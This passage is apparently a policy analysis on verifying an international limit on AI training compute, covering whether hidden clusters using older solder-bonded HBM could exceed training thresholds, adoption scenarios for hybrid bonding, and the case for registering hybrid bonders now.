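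Using HBM4 instead of HBM6 would add only modestly to a hidden cluster's power use. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 GB/s uses about 40 watts, or 41 GB/s per watt. The projected HBM5 stack would be almost as efficient, using 100 watts for 4,000 GB/s, and HBM6 would reach about 67 GB/s per watt. The memory in a cluster of 1,000 accelerators with eight HBM4 stacks each would therefore use about 320 kilowatts, and HBM6 could deliver the same data for about 200. That 120-kilowatt difference would matter little to a government hiding a cluster of this size, though the same saving per accelerator would matter to a company running a million of them.

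How much the lost bandwidth matters depends on what the cluster does. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor spends much of the time waiting for memory. When the model reads a prompt, the processor can work on all the tokens together, so arithmetic speed is often the limit. Ma and Patterson compare training to reading a prompt. Scher and colleagues also consider memory less important than operations per second, so they measure clusters in H100-equivalents.

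That distinction has become less clear. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reasoning models generate many more tokens per query, which makes memory bandwidth more valuable. Developers also train these models partly by having them generate large numbers of answers, so slow memory would delay that stage of training too. Software can recover some of the lost speed by processing many answers at once.

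Even Nvidia may accept slower memory than it planned. It had planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra but is considering 8-high HBM4E, or HBM4 in 8-high or 12-high stacks, according to TrendForce research cited by 헤럴드경제 미주판. A violator has no customers to lose to a faster competitor, so it could accept even slower memory.

### Could a cluster with older memory break the limit?

The H100 is a good test because its HBM3 memory uses solder. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor it from 10^22. They calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 in 7.3 days. Other proposals set higher limits. Of the four in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that prohibit training above a fixed amount, one sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

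The table extends the calculation by Scher and colleagues to larger clusters, on the optimistic assumption that efficiency does not fall as the cluster grows.

| Training prohibited above | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^27 operations | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

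If poor memory halved the speed of training, these times would double. A thousand accelerators would still reach 10^24 in less than a month and 10^25 in less than eight months.

Capacity would not stop them either. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb for training, that is room for a model with 5 trillion parameters, far larger than anyone could usefully train with 10^24 operations. (The calculation leaves out the memory needed for intermediate results.)

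A limit of 10^27 is much harder to break in secret because the violator would need a far larger cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, although they do not rule out hiding one. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding such a site by its size, whatever kind of memory it used.

Older memory could also become more useful to a violator as algorithms improve. Unless an agreement's restrictions on research stop that progress, a cluster too weak to be dangerous in 2027 may be strong enough in 2035. So inspectors can't simply wait for solder-bonded HBM to become too slow to matter.

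Inspectors could stop monitoring solder equipment only if it could no longer supply a violator. For that to happen, memory makers would have to close their solder lines and account for the machines, and stockpiled stacks would have to wear out or come under inspection. Even then, inspectors would probably need to check occasionally, because companies will keep using thermocompression bonders to package processors.

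### Three scenarios for the switch

The dates below are scenarios based on three assumptions: most new HBM is hybrid-bonded three years after the first product, the last declared solder line closes three years after that, and its stacks last five more years. A three-year overlap is plausible because HBM3E, introduced in 2023, is still common in late 2026. Five years is the upper end of the lifetime SK hynix requires before it adopts hybrid bonding.

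| | Adoption with HBM4E | Adoption with HBM5 | Adoption with HBM6 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hybrid-bonded HBM on sale | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Most new HBM is hybrid-bonded | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Last declared solder line closes | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Its last stacks wear out | 2039 | 2041 | 2044 |

In every scenario, inspectors would have to cover both methods for 11 years. That figure follows from the assumptions and could be higher, since stacks in storage may outlast those in daily use.

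Adoption with HBM4E is the least likely scenario, because SK hynix does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready by then. It would also probably be limited to 16-high stacks, in which customers have shown little interest. If HBM4E made up half of all new HBM and a fifth of it was 16-high and hybrid-bonded, only 10 percent of new HBM would be hybrid-bonded. Inspectors would need to monitor one or two new memory lines by 2028, but most of their effort would still go to solder.

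If the switch comes with HBM5, the most likely scenario, inspectors would have about three years to prepare. They could use that time to agree on how to count placements and to test the method on Samsung's planned line. From 2030 they would have to know how many layers are hybrid-bonded in each version of HBM5. The years from 2033 to 2036 could be the hardest, because memory makers would be retiring many solder machines at once. Inspectors would need to follow each of those machines to a declared buyer or watch its owner destroy it.

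A longer delay could follow if JEDEC allows much taller stacks or if hybrid bonding remains too expensive and hard to control. Solder is also improving. Hanmi's new bonder for wide dies can join them without flux, the chemical that normally removes oxide from solder, and Mujtaba reports that this makes the bond stronger and the stack thinner. With a longer delay, inspectors would have to add these solder machines to their lists, and until 2033 they would find hybrid bonders used almost entirely for processors, image sensors and flash memory. Hybrid bonding might never become the main method for HBM, and monitoring solder equipment would then remain the larger task.

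Wafer counts at memory factories would cover both methods in all three scenarios, so inspectors should not drop them to pay for monitoring bonders.

### Registering hybrid bonders now or waiting

The best argument for registering hybrid bonders now is that the list would be short, probably fewer than 300 machines.

Nobody kept a list of AI chips from the start, and some may now be impossible to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that about a million, or 5 percent of the total, would remain unaccounted for. If inspectors lost track of the same share of a future fleet of 700 hybrid bonders, 35 machines would be missing, each able to make memory for thousands of accelerators a year. The actual loss might be smaller, because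 there are fewer bonders than chips and they need regular service, which should make them easier to trace.

The early machines are also the most likely to be resold. Many are in laboratories and on trial lines, and their owners may sell them when more accurate models arrive. Besi would know who first bought a machine but might not know who has it now.

More companies may soon supply hybrid bonders, too. In July 2026, TrendForce relayed a report that a hybrid bonder from SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, was believed to have passed Samsung's qualification. If that is right, Samsung could begin equipping its lines with machines that don't appear in any outside supplier's records.

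The draft agreement's rules for AI chips would be a good model for the register. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to submit a register of their larger chip clusters and require an update every 90 days. Owners would have to announce any planned chip transfer at least 14 days ahead. Broken or retired chips would count as working until officials certify their destruction. The last rule would be especially useful for bonders, because a buyer might repair an old one or use it for parts.

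One reason to wait is political. No agreement exists, and Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will for one is missing. Acting now would require Besi to share customer information for a purpose that may never arise, and its customers might object. Waiting may also do little harm, because Dutch companies generally have to keep business records for seven years. Besi's recent sales history would survive a short delay, although the records might not include later resales.

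Forecasts of adoption have also been unreliable. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* relayed a prediction that hybrid bonding would reach a share of around 50 percent by 2028. Within a year, SK hynix had ruled it out for HBM4E. An agency that had built an inspection program around that forecast would have trained people and bought equipment years too soon.

The most serious objection is that hybrid bonders could distract inspectors from the machines that make HBM today. For several years, a violator would be far more likely to use thermocompression bonders than hybrid bonders. But officials may prefer a short list of new hybrid bonders to a long list of thermocompression bonders, many of which have nothing to do with memory.

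These objections apply much more to inspecting the machines than to listing them. The list would be short enough for a few people to maintain, and before any agreement exists, governments could ask bonder makers to keep their records and note resales. Seals, sensors and regular visits are expensive and can wait until a memory maker is about to sell hybrid-bonded HBM. Registering the machines now and inspecting them later would leave most of the money and staff for solder equipment.

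### Stacked processors may justify a register sooner

Hybrid bonders already make parts of some AI accelerators, such as AMD's MI300, and that production does not depend on what memory makers decide. According to TrendForce, Samsung's contract chipmaking business introduced 3D Cube-H, a method of stacking dies with hybrid bonding, in June 2026 and is promoting it for AI chips.

Stacking memory and logic together could increase this use. Ma and Patterson recommend research on such stacking because generating text needs a lot of bandwidth and relatively little arithmetic. They estimate that putting compute circuits into the base die of an HBM stack would cut the power needed to move data at the same bandwidth by a factor of two to three. Custom designs with more closely spaced connections could also raise the bandwidth. The main difficulty is heat, and they suggest running the logic at a lower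 speed and voltage to reduce it.

A violator can usually avoid stacked processors, just as it can avoid hybrid-bonded memory. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell processors, for example, do not stack their logic dies. So a register would not cover every undeclared AI processor.

China may be an exception. If its researchers succeed in bonding memory directly onto older logic, hybrid bonding could become China's best way to build a competitive AI chip. A violator there would then have a reason to use hybrid bonders instead of avoiding them, and inspectors would want to know where the machines are even if SK hynix, Samsung and Micron were still stacking all their HBM with solder.
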